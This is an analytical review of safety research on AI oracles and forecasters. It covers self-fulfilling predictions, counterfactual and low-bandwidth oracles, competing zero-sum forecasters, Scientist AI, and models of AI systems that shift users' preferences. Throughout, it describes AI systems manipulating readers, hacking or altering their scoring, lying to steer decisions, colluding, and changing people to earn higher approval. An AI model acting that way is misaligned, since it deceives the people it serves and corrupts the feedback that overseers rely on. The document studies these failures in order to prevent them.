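The entry's author soon saw a danger in linking such forecasts together. If the users consult another oracle during the silent week, their message can contain a prediction of the week after, and so on. A hostile AI that arose years later could then affect messages in the present. The discussion led to a rule that nobody uses an oracle for N days after an erasure on a question that looks N days ahead. When questions look far ahead, this can make oracles unavailable most of the time. If people asked one question a day about the year ahead, with a 1%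 chance of erasure each time, they would on average have 100 days of answers followed by 365 days of silence. For a personal forecast, it might be enough to apply the silence to one user and one topic.

Even a single extra oracle can spoil the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure nobody should put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Suppose two companies run versions of the invented app, each hiding 1% of its forecasts independently. When one app hides its forecast, the user nearly always sees the other's. If people react to either app in the same way, both forecasts settle where

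p = 0.99 × (0.2 + 0.6p) + 0.01 × 0.4

which gives about 49.8%. That is almost exactly the self-confirming forecast of 50% and well above the 40% that the design should give, though each company has followed the instructions. A comment on Dai's post describes this problem and suggests that the companies share one random draw. Both apps would then hide their forecasts from the same users, and the answer would return to 40%. This requires competitors to cooperate, and every other source of such forecasts would have to join in.

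Hubinger and colleagues add that other AI systems might work out what the hidden answer would have been and act on it. They conclude that the question has to be about a world with no powerful AI. If most people use AI assistants, a forecast about such a world would be hard to make and of limited use.

The judge may also rely on the system making the forecast. In the contest, Evan Hubinger proposed having a person answer the question after an erasure, with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and rewarding the oracle for matching the person's answer. A commenter pointed out that the oracle could achieve a perfect match by answering every question with an argument so convincing that the reader would repeat it as their own answer. An assistant that helps users reflect on their year could shape their verdicts in the same way, even if its forecasts stayed hidden.

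### Protecting the score

Dai at first argued that the oracle couldn't cheat if its answer went only to a secure program that measured the distance between the answer and the label. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which the oracle might be able to affect. Making that machine hard to hack is the same problem as confining the oracle.

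Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't train a system to do this, so the question is what goal the system has learned. Dai then distinguished a system that tries to make its answers close to the labels from one that tries to make the program report a small distance. The two behave identically until the second has a chance to hack the program, so training can't select one over the other. Dai added that even the first might try to change the labels. For endorsement, that would mean changing the user's verdict or the record of it.

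The risk also depends on the form of the answer. When an oracle forecasts a verdict of 0 or 1, its score comes from subtracting the forecast from the verdict, which leaves the oracle little to exploit. Dai's own entry in the contest asks an oracle to write the posts that an online forum would rate most highly in some future period if nobody had seen the oracle's answer. A machine learning model then judges how closely the oracle's posts resemble the real ones. Dai recognised that the oracle might write text that exploits weaknesses in that model.

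### Behaviour outside the training cases

Christiano's guarantee covers behaviour that is common enough to appear in the hidden cases. If a system tries to manipulate people in many of its answers, some of those answers will be hidden, and training will penalise them. But if only 1% of answers are hidden, a single attempt has a 99% chance of reaching a reader, so the system gives up very little expected reward by trying once.

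A system would do this only if it cared about something besides its score on the current question. Dai thought gradient descent unlikely to produce such a system, since training would penalize any accuracy it sacrificed for the sake of later questions. Hubinger was less confident, because a system that cares about what happens beyond the current question might be simpler, and so easier for training to find, especially if one question can affect the next. With year-long forecasts for thousands of users, questions would constantly affect one another. The design removes the reward for manipulation within each question, but it doesn't determine what goals a trained system will have, and Dai considered it misleading to call such oracles safe without qualification.

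### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's companion design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a list of answers that its designers believe are harmless. At the extreme, it can only answer yes or no. A short answer leaves no room for an elaborate manipulative argument. The oracle must maximize only its current reward, or it could build a dangerous message out of several harmless answers. Two oracles that each supply half of a long answer could do the same, unless someone can check the first half before asking for the second.

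Because people act on the answer, the developer can base the oracle's reward on their later verdict, which may be entirely subjective. For example, funders choosing a research project could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This method suits questions where hearing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

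Forecasts of endorsement often fail that condition. If the invented app could announce only 0 or 1, its only options would be the two forecasts that push its users furthest apart. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for this design are those where giving an answer can make it likely to come true, and a short list of permitted answers doesn't prevent that.

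## Competing forecasters and set-valued answers

People usually consult a forecaster because they have a decision to make, so they need to read the answer. A developer can ask for conditional forecasts of what would follow from each action people could take. Most forecasts change events by changing what people do, and a conditional forecast already takes the action as given.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is accurate, because 90% triggers the care and 20% prevents it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without the extra care. A pair of conditional forecasts, one with the care and one without it, would give the staff the information they need.

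### One forecaster can talk people out of the better action

The staff can check only the forecast for the action they take, so the forecaster can lie about the other action without being penalized. Whether a patient dies is also easier to predict without the extra care, where an honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.16 with the care. The forecaster therefore scores best by claiming that the extra care would raise the risk of death above 90%, so that the staff withhold it.

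Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how general this problem is. In their example, which Hudson retells, action A has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action B has a 25% chance. The person takes whichever action has the better forecast, and the forecaster earns the logarithmic score. The forecaster honestly reports 25% for B in both rows below.

| Forecast for A | Action taken | Expected score |
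|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | A | −0.69 |
| 20% | B | −0.56 |

The forecaster gains 0.13 by understating how good A is, and nobody discovers the lie because nobody tries A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that such a person gets the best action from a single forecaster. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which one the person wants. Without symmetry, the developer would have to specify how good each outcome is, which is often the hardest part of the problem.

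One solution is to take the worse-looking action occasionally. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a scoring method in which every action has some chance of being selected, and the score is divided by the chance of the action taken. If the person takes B 1% of the time, a score earned on B is multiplied by 100. The expected total then doesn't depend on the chances, so the forecaster gains nothing by shifting them. But the person must sometimes take bad actions, which in the hospital would mean withholding care from patients who need it. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their choices, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

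### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's own solution uses two or more forecasters, each of which makes a forecast for every action. Once the person has acted and the outcome o is known, forecaster i receives

S_i = s(p_i, o) − average of s(p_j, o) over the other forecasters j

where s is a proper scoring rule and p_i is forecaster i's forecast for the action taken. The scores always add up to zero. Moving the person from A to B still makes the outcome easier to predict, but it does so for everyone. With two honest forecasters, it raises both raw scores by 0.13, and the subtraction cancels the gain.

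The person also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the person believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. If one forecaster says 20% for A and the other honestly says 50%, the person still takes A, and the liar loses 0.22 to its rival. If one overstates B at 60%, the person takes B, and the liar loses 0.25 to a rival that said 25%.

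If both forecasters say 20% for A, the person takes B and both score zero. But either one could raise its forecast for A to 50%. The person would then take A, and that forecaster would score 0.22. Hudson's proof generalises this argument. In an equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, every expected score is zero. Whenever forecasters overrate a bad action or underrate the best one, at least one could score above zero by being honest. So in every equilibrium the person takes the best action, and the forecasts for that action are honest.

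Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The guarantee is weaker for actions nobody takes. This matters if a developer uses the forecasts to train an assistant, because most of the responses evaluated never reach a user. Adding some randomness to the choice of action fixes this weakness, and with competing forecasters the person needs to randomise only among actions they would be willing to take.

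The list of actions also has to be detailed. If a diner asks only about restaurants, a forecaster can still influence what they order, for instance by predicting a disappointing meal so that they choose something cheap. Longer lists are manageable because the person can repeatedly compare one half with the other and keep the better half, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network generated the true probabilities, and a simulated person with fixed preferences tended to choose the actions whose forecasts they preferred. Training deliberately included the reward for influencing the person's choice, which ordinary supervised training leaves out.

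Without competition, the forecaster became very accurate about whichever action the person took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the person's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because the worse the forecast for an action was, the more the forecaster gained by steering the person away from it. Forecasters trained with zero-sum scores kept improving on both measures.

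Hudson then retrained forecasters that had already learned to steer. Scoring a forecaster against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as a stop-gradient, because the two methods produce nearly identical training steps. Scoring it against a slightly different forecast from the same network removed the steering faster and more thoroughly. These results are encouraging, but the simulated person's preferences never changed, and Hudson hasn't tested the method on real-world data.

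In a discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a post about the finished project, Hudson doubts that incentives learned only from cases where forecasts have no effect would carry over to cases where forecasts affect the outcome. If Hudson is right, developers would have to use zero-sum scores on live decisions.

### What the forecasters have to know and want

Hudson's proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one is mistaken, a better-informed rival can profit by steering the person's choice. Suppose one forecaster reports its honest belief that B has a 5% chance of a good outcome, when the true chance is 25%. Its rival can claim 51% so that the person takes B instead of A. The rival then earns about 0.08 on average, where honesty would have earned it nothing, because the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of 51% less than one of 5% when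 the true chance is 25%. Hudson thinks differences in knowledge matter less when both forecasts come from the same model.

But using one model for both makes collusion easier. If both forecasters falsely say 20% for A, neither loses anything, and the only deterrent is that either could gain by giving a different forecast. Two copies of a model that cared which action people took could keep up the lie without losing anything. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs payments for experts who have a stake in the decision, but setting them exactly requires knowing what the expert wants, which a developer worried about a model's hidden goals doesn't know.

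Cooperation between forecasters can also help keep them honest. If the person averages forecasts from three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to correct the average alone. Hudson proves that forecasters will again be honest about the best action if groups of them can act together, because the others can jointly exploit anyone whose lie would change the decision.

### Forecasting the judge's own approval

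Suppose the two actions are giving the amateur violinist plain advice and using persuasion, and the outcome is whether the user endorses the help a year later. Honest forecasters would put the chance of endorsement at 70% for plain advice and 90% for persuasion. Competition gives them no reason to favour either action, but a developer who always takes the action with the higher forecast will choose persuasion. The incentive to influence the user now comes from the developer's rule for choosing, and honest forecasts make that rule more effective.

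The user could avoid this by choosing personally, as long as the forecasts cover more than approval. The developer could ask for forecasts of four outcomes, combining staying in or leaving the orchestra with endorsing or not endorsing the help. The user would then see that persuasion usually leads to leaving the orchestra and endorsing the help, and could reject it. Hudson's theorem allows for this, since it requires only that the person can rank the outcomes when choosing. The theorem doesn't show that the ranking is right, and the frightened flyer could reject therapy in the same way.

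In 2020, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different payment scheme, in which the expert chooses the action and receives a share of the resulting utility. This solves the problem of A and B because, if a good outcome is worth 1, choosing A earns an expected 0.5 and choosing B earns 0.25. But if the developer measures utility by asking the violinist a year later, persuasion earns 0.9 and plain advice earns 0.7, so the expert earns more by changing the user. Hudson notes that the method can fail when outcomes alter the person's utility function or their ability to report it.

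*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) similarly scores a recommendation by its value to the person, given some externally recorded fact. A developer could fix those values in advance and give no credit for approval from users who had left the orchestra. The AI would then gain nothing from persuasion, but the developer would have to decide beforehand, for every user, which changes count. The paper also warns that ordinary scoring fails when people always follow the advice and see only the result of the action they took, as is usual when they give their verdicts a year later.

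A forecast of approval can also change the verdict directly, even when the action stays the same. In the invented app, everyone gets the same advice, and reading the forecast alone moves endorsement according to f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Conditioning on the action doesn't help with this, but competition does. Both forecasters face the same uncertainty about the outcome, so it cancels out and only their inaccuracy counts. Under squared error, forecaster 1's expected score is

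(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

where q is the true probability once users have read both forecasts. If users respond to the average of the two, the only equilibrium is for both to say 50%. If both announced 100%, endorsement would be 80%, and either could gain by announcing slightly less. Competition removes the reward for pushing users to an extreme, but the forecasts still move them from the 40% who would endorse the advice without seeing any forecast.

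### Reporting a set of answers

When several forecasts would each come true if announced, even a forecaster with nothing to gain helps decide the outcome by choosing one. Heitzig proposes removing this choice, though the forecast would still influence the outcome. In the startup example, the founder and investors react so that a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would be accurate once announced. The 80% forecast is unstable, since a slightly different forecast would lead away from it. If the forecaster picks one of the three, it makes a decision about the founder's future that nobody asked it to make. Heitzig would instead have it report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that the developer fixes in advance.

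A simple rule requiring the true probability to lie within the set after the oracle announces that set would leave the oracle with as much choice as before. 10% alone, 90% alone and the whole range from 0 to 100% would all pass.

Heitzig's stricter rule allows for readers who focus on part of an answer, such as an optimist who hears "10% to 90%" and acts on the 90%. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result when a reader adopts any part of it. Adopting no part counts as getting no forecast, so the set always includes the startup's 40% chance without a forecast.

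The oracle can build the set from there. Announcing 40% would lower the chance to about 31%, so it adds 31%. Announcing 31% alone would lead to about 23%, and announcing both figures would lead to about 27%, so it adds those too. It continues until announcing any part of the set leads to no new value, and it also includes any values that the additions approach without reaching. The result is a fixed point, because applying the procedure again returns the same set. It is also the smallest one, because every other set that meets the rule contains it.

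For the startup, the smallest set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, although either would come true if announced, because reactions starting from 40% lead downwards. Heitzig also describes an even-handed version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which here gives the whole range from 10% to 90%.

The answer is simpler if the oracle can report only an unbroken range. Suppose higher forecasts never lower the true probability, and announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing a single value within it. Heitzig proves that the smallest range then runs from the probability with no forecast, which a counterfactual oracle would report, to the self-confirming forecast that repeated questioning would reach. For the invented app, that is 40% to 50%. The width of the range shows how much the forecast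 itself might matter.

A range helps with a decision only when every value in it supports the same choice. A developer who will keep some advice if at least 30% of users endorse it can act on "40% to 50%", but one whose threshold is 45% can't. A founder who hears "10% to 90%" learns mainly that success depends on how people respond. In Heitzig's example, the uncertainty unsettles them, and the startup ends up with about a 41% chance of success. Heitzig proves that the smallest set that meets the rule covers everything from 0 to 100% only if every other set that meets it does too.

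The two versions differ most for people who are easily influenced. If users believed any forecast they read, but 40% would endorse the advice without one, the smallest set would contain only 40%, while the even-handed version would contain every probability. Heitzig leaves open which version is better. For later verdicts, the smallest set has the advantage of starting from what people think without a forecast.

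The proposal is a mathematical construction, and using it in practice would require data that are hard to get. The oracle has to predict how people would react to many sets it never announces, but the only outcome it can use to correct those predictions is the one that follows the set it does announce.

### Scientist AI

Heitzig presents the construction as a possible component of Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The programme aims to build a powerful Predictor with no goals of its own. Separate software, called the Scaffold, queries the Predictor and selects what to release.

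An earlier paper from the programme suggested asking what would happen if someone deleted the answer. Bengio and colleagues (2026) instead treat the announcement as an action and have the Predictor forecast its effects. The Scaffold then looks for a fixed point, which for the app is 50%. If there is none, it can choose a forecast that comes close. If there are several, it has to choose by explicit, auditable criteria, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. In the bank example, it would announce 10% instead of 90%, provided someone had listed a bank run as a harm.

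The Scaffold also withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much compared with giving no answer. Bengio and colleagues leave it to people to define harm and call this a very difficult normative question. To apply the test to later endorsement, someone would have to decide whether giving up an orchestra counts as harm. Heitzig's rule would avoid that decision when several forecasts are accurate, but it produces a set, while the Scaffold releases a single answer.

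The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers must not choose between versions by how accurate their forecasts prove in use, so a company could not keep whichever version of its app has the smallest error. The dataset also separates facts from things people said. It would record a verdict as "the user said the help was good", which is true even if the help was bad. The Predictor could then forecast what users will say without treating their approval as proof of quality. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that it would find the right answer to a contested moral question.

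They also want training to treat equivalent futures alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move becomes the actual probability. A predictor could steer the number to a target while staying perfectly accurate, by forecasting 75% below the target and 25% above it. If training treats mirror-image futures alike, any tendency to steer towards +10 has to come with an equal tendency to steer towards −10, so the predictor can't aim for +10 alone. It could still aim for zero, which is its own mirror image. This protection is probably weaker for opinions, because approval and disapproval are seldom equally likely given a person's past.

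The main safety theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm would require it to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

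This figure is only an illustration, and independence is a poor assumption for gradual influence, because a Predictor that wrongly rated flattery as harmless would make the same mistake with every user. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, and nobody can directly compute either of its two numbers in practice. *AI Safety* (2026), which describes the programme from outside, recommends supplementing the Predictor with partly independent checks.

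The fixed dataset protects only the current round of training. Bengio and colleagues allow the next round to include data on what happened after people read the Predictor's answers. A later Predictor could then accurately describe opinions that earlier forecasts had helped to form.

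## Reward functions that change: the formal model and eight objectives

An assistant that people talk to every day can change them through anything it does, whereas a forecaster changes people only through what it announces. The people the assistant has changed may then decide its reward. To study such systems, Carroll and colleagues modified the standard mathematical model of an acting system so that the person's standards can change over time.

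### Adding a changing person to the model

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of world states and a set A of actions. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for that step. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the system's horizon of H steps.

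An MDP's reward function stays the same throughout. That suits chess, where a win is worth 1 from the first move to the last. In the orchestra example, a fixed reward function would mean that the user judges the assistant by the same standard before and after giving up the orchestra.

A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ is everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each one has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the transition function becomes

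T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so one action can change the world, the person or both.

Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps that occur while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober person can have firm views on how a bartender should treat them when they are drunk. So it isn't enough to treat θ as one more fact about the world and keep a single reward function. The obvious way to do that scores each step by the person's standards at that step, which assumes without argument that the drunk customer's standards should decide how the bartender treats them.

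Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every cognitive state the person could reach. The developer then has to choose a utility function U, which assigns a value to each complete course of events. With U chosen, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP in which the state records everything that has happened and the only reward is U, given at the end. This conversion works for any U, so it gives no basis for choosing one.

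The model also needs a baseline, because people change over a year whatever an AI does. It assumes an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing. Another policy π influences the person if it alters the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

An objective has an influence incentive, in the sense used so far, if every best policy meets this condition.

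### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back. Bob starts in his natural state. His rating of each step depends on his state at the time:

| Bob's cognitive state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
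| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he stops believing them. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

The real-time objective adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. The final-reward objective scores every step by the preferences Bob has at the end, so it is the formal version of rewarding later endorsement. A single yes or no after a year is cruder than a sum of ratings, but both rely on the person's later preferences.

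| Steps | Real-time: do nothing | Real-time: always influence | Final reward: do nothing | Final reward: always influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

Under the real-time objective, the AI does best to leave Bob alone if the horizon is one or two steps, and to make him a believer if it is three or more. Under the final-reward objective, making him a believer is already best with a horizon of one step.

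The same comparison works with other numbers. Let natural Bob rate inaction at n and conspiracy theories at −c, and let influenced Bob rate the theories at g. Over H steps, the real-time objective favours influence when

g(H − 1) − c > nH

and the final-reward objective favours it when g > n. The cost c has dropped out of the second condition. Natural Bob could rate the theories at minus a million, and a system rewarded by his final verdict would still gain by showing them to him.

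### Making people mark more generously

Bob's two selves disagree about what the AI should do, but Carroll and colleagues also describe a case in which both selves prefer inaction and the real-time objective still favors influence. The person initially rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The objective favors influence because the influenced self rates both options higher.

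Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50. The best policy under the real-time objective influences the person for nine steps and does nothing on the last, which earns 185. The best policy under the final-reward objective does nothing for nine steps and influences the person on the tenth, just before the person's final self scores it. That self scores generously, so the policy earns 245.

A developer could reasonably object that the two sets of marks aren't on the same scale, so nobody should compare or add them. The same objection applies to most real feedback. A satisfaction score of 4 from someone who has grown fond of an assistant may mean no more than a 3 did a year earlier, but it still produces a higher reward.

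### A personal trainer with the same numbers

A second example uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. After exercising, she is energetic, rates nudges at 100, and wants the AI to keep giving them even when she is tired.

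Many people would protect Bob but nudge Diana. Yet the two cases are mathematically identical, so an objective that depends only on the numbers has to treat them alike. The examples of the violinist and the frightened flyer showed the same problem with a single pair of percentages. Having a full set of ratings from every self doesn't solve it.

Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she might reasonably want to be left alone. They also accept that the result depends on what the model leaves out. A developer could write an objective that treats exercise and conspiracy theories differently. But the developer would have to decide, topic by topic, which changes are good, and users of a general-purpose assistant would soon raise a topic that nobody had considered.

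### How far ahead the system plans

Researchers have disagreed about whether shortening an AI's horizon prevents influence. Some recommend short horizons, because an AI that ignores the future has no reason to change people for the sake of later reward. Others have found influence even at a horizon of one step, and at YouTube a longer horizon was meant to remove one kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, it gives the AI more time to recover any reward it gives up by influencing someone, and it makes the objective count long-term harm.

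One of the paper's numerical examples contains all three effects. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon | Effect of the horizon | Totals without and with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too short to change the person | — |
| 2 to 5 | Influence is possible but doesn't pay | 5 and 4 at five steps |
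| 6 to 15 | Influence is the best policy | 6 and 10 at six steps |
| 16 or more | The falling rewards make it a bad policy again | 16 and 15 at sixteen steps |

If the benefits of influence last, a long enough horizon always favours it. Carroll and colleagues prove this for the real-time objective in a simple class of cases, where a person has two possible cognitive states, nothing is random, and the change from the first state to the second is permanent. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

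r̄(π, s′, θ_changed) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_original) > ε

where ε is a positive number, s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state just after the influence, and the maximum is over policies π₀ that never influence the person. Then there is a horizon beyond which every best policy influences the person.

In the proof, the AI loses a fixed amount of reward over the certain number of steps it takes to reach the changed state. From then on, it gains more than ε per step on average, so its total gain eventually exceeds the loss, however large. If changing someone loses the AI 1,000 points and then gains it half a point a day, the gain exceeds the loss after about five and a half years.

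When policies have equal long-run average rewards, the best one may keep changing as the horizon grows. In one contrived case, influencing the person earns 1 at every step, while leaving them alone earns slightly more than 0 at the first step and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence is then best at every odd horizon and worst at every even one.

The theorem covers bad changes and also good ones, such as when a literature course leaves its students enjoying books more for the rest of their lives.

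### Clickbait and hidden horizons

Clickbait is an example of influence that increases total reward only over short horizons. In an illustration with invented numbers, a user who trusts a site rates a real news story at 3 and a clickbait story at 4. One clickbait story permanently disillusions the user, who then rates news at 1 and clickbait at 0.

A system that looks one step ahead shows the trusting user clickbait, because the user rates it 4 and news 3, and gets ratings of 1 from then on. A system that always looks two steps ahead shows news first, because news followed by clickbait totals 3 + 4 = 7, while clickbait followed by news totals 4 + 1 = 5. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it never shows clickbait. If the interaction had a known last step, it would show clickbait then.

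YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the test succeeded. They warn that a horizon long enough to reveal the drawbacks of clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn that habit-forming recommendations increase its reward. It is still an open question whether real recommenders learn this.

A system can also have a longer horizon than its developers intended. Suppose a video site predicts how long a user's whole session will last after each possible recommendation, and always shows the video with the highest prediction. It then collects new data, retrains the predictor and repeats. This is a standard reinforcement learning procedure, in which each round evaluates the current policy over a session and then improves it. If the predictions are accurate enough, the site ends up with the policy that maximises watch time over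 the whole session, even though it only chose one video at a time.

The same reasoning applies to later verdicts. A developer might train an assistant one reply at a time, reward each reply with a forecast of the user's approval a year later, and keep retraining the forecaster on new verdicts. The assistant would then have an effective horizon of a year. The argument is weaker in practice because estimating long-term effects is hard and users change between rounds, but nobody has yet measured how much weaker.

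### Eight objectives

Since no horizon removes all influence incentives, Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices of U. In the table below, r_t(θ) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. The person's first cognitive state is θ₀ and the last is θ_H. Each sum is over all steps, and the AI maximises the expected value of U.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
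| Real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Often pays to change people into ones who give higher ratings |
| Final reward | Σ r_t(θ_H) | People judge better in retrospect | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Σ r_t(θ₀) | Ignoring changed preferences should remove the reason to change them | Can lock people into their first preferences, or change them anyway |
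| Natural-shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ given inaction) r_t(θ) | People should be free to change as they would have without the AI | Gives no credit for improving on that change, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t), using only policies that leave the probabilities of all cognitive states as they are under inaction | A direct ban should prevent influence | May leave the AI with almost nothing to do |
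| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t), one step at a time | An AI that ignores the future can't invest in changing people | Makes the AI less capable and misses influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | Σ r_t(θ*) for one chosen θ* | Some standpoint is the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Σ r_t(θ) at least as high as under inaction for every θ, with no possible gain for one θ that costs the others nothing | No self should be worse off because the AI exists | Often permits only inaction |

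The natural-shifts objective grew out of an earlier study of recommender systems. CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, describes that study's proposal as a way for companies to choose algorithms that stay closer to how users' preferences would naturally evolve. A softer version of the constrained objective penalises the AI for shifting preferences instead of forbidding such shifts. The privileged standpoint could be an idealised one, such as what the person would want if fully informed, though perhaps no one would ever reach it.

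Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks resembles real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. A chatbot trained on ratings that users give at the end of a conversation resembles final reward. Ordinary RLHF could fit two objectives, depending on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, the annotator judges after the last step, as in final reward. If each reply is a step, training optimizes only one step ahead, as in myopic reward.

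These matches are loose, and they assume that the AI can tell a person's cognitive state from what it observes, that people in the same state react alike, and that training covers the situations the AI will meet later. If these assumptions fail, the learned reward blends the views of many people in many cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues treat such a blend as a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose.

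### Protecting the first preferences

The initial-reward objective seems to avoid the problem with later verdicts if the developer uses natural Bob's ratings, because the AI then leaves him alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer collects his ratings, the AI keeps showing him more of them forever, and it would try to turn him back if he happened to stop believing them. Collecting new ratings every few months might not help, since a believer would ask for more of the same.

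Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and give another example based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which a person and an AI cook soup together. At first, the player cares only about the score and delivering finished dishes. After carrying an onion to the pot, the player comes to like that job somewhat too. An AI that maximises the player's initial preferences would block the way to the onions, even when fetching one would raise the score, because a player who liked carrying onions would deliver fewer dishes.

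The initial-reward objective can also push people away from their first preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lived as a poet, he would hate it.

Derek initially values being a poet, so an AI that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one. His cognitive state changes from ambitious to miserable, and he now rates each step at −10. His misery earns the AI no reward, but the AI can't satisfy his initial preferences without causing it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the later unhappiness in such examples can be arbitrarily large, because the objective doesn't count it.

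The change in Derek is a side effect, whereas turning Bob into a believer is the AI's means of getting higher ratings. Some earlier definitions count only influence that serves as a means, and designs such as path-specific objectives aim to remove only that kind. The DR-MDP definition counts both, so it is useful for judging whether the person will change but of little use for judging whether an AI is scheming.

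Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies in each example. The privileged objective isn't in the table below because its best policy depends on the chosen standpoint.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Makes him a believer | Leaves him alone | Shows news until the last step, then clickbait |
| Final | Makes him a believer | Makes him a poet until the last step | Shows news |
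| Initial | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait |
| Natural-shifts | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

The final-reward objective does well on clickbait because a disillusioned user gives everything that happened a low rating. Buyers in the mock shop similarly gave low ratings to the chatbot that had misled them.

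In Derek's case, the final-reward policy keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him, apparently because he then returns to his old self and gives his verdict as someone who admires poets and has just been one. An assistant could similarly make a user miserable for a year, then restore the user's old outlook in time for the survey.

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid an unwelcome change in all three examples, and they do so by keeping to the default every time. In the trainer example, which has the same numbers as Bob's, they would also leave Diana inactive.

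### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow some influence without anyone having to decide which influence is legitimate. "UD" stands for unambiguously desirable. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total that policy π earns when a person in cognitive state θ rates every step. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

Inaction always passes, because it is being compared with itself. The "Pareto" part therefore also rules out a policy if another policy that passes would be better for at least one self and no worse for the rest.

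Over ten steps, natural Bob gives inaction a total of 100. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories once, natural Bob's total falls to −10, while influenced Bob's rises from −1,000 to −800. Natural Bob's loss is enough to rule the policy out, and only inaction passes.

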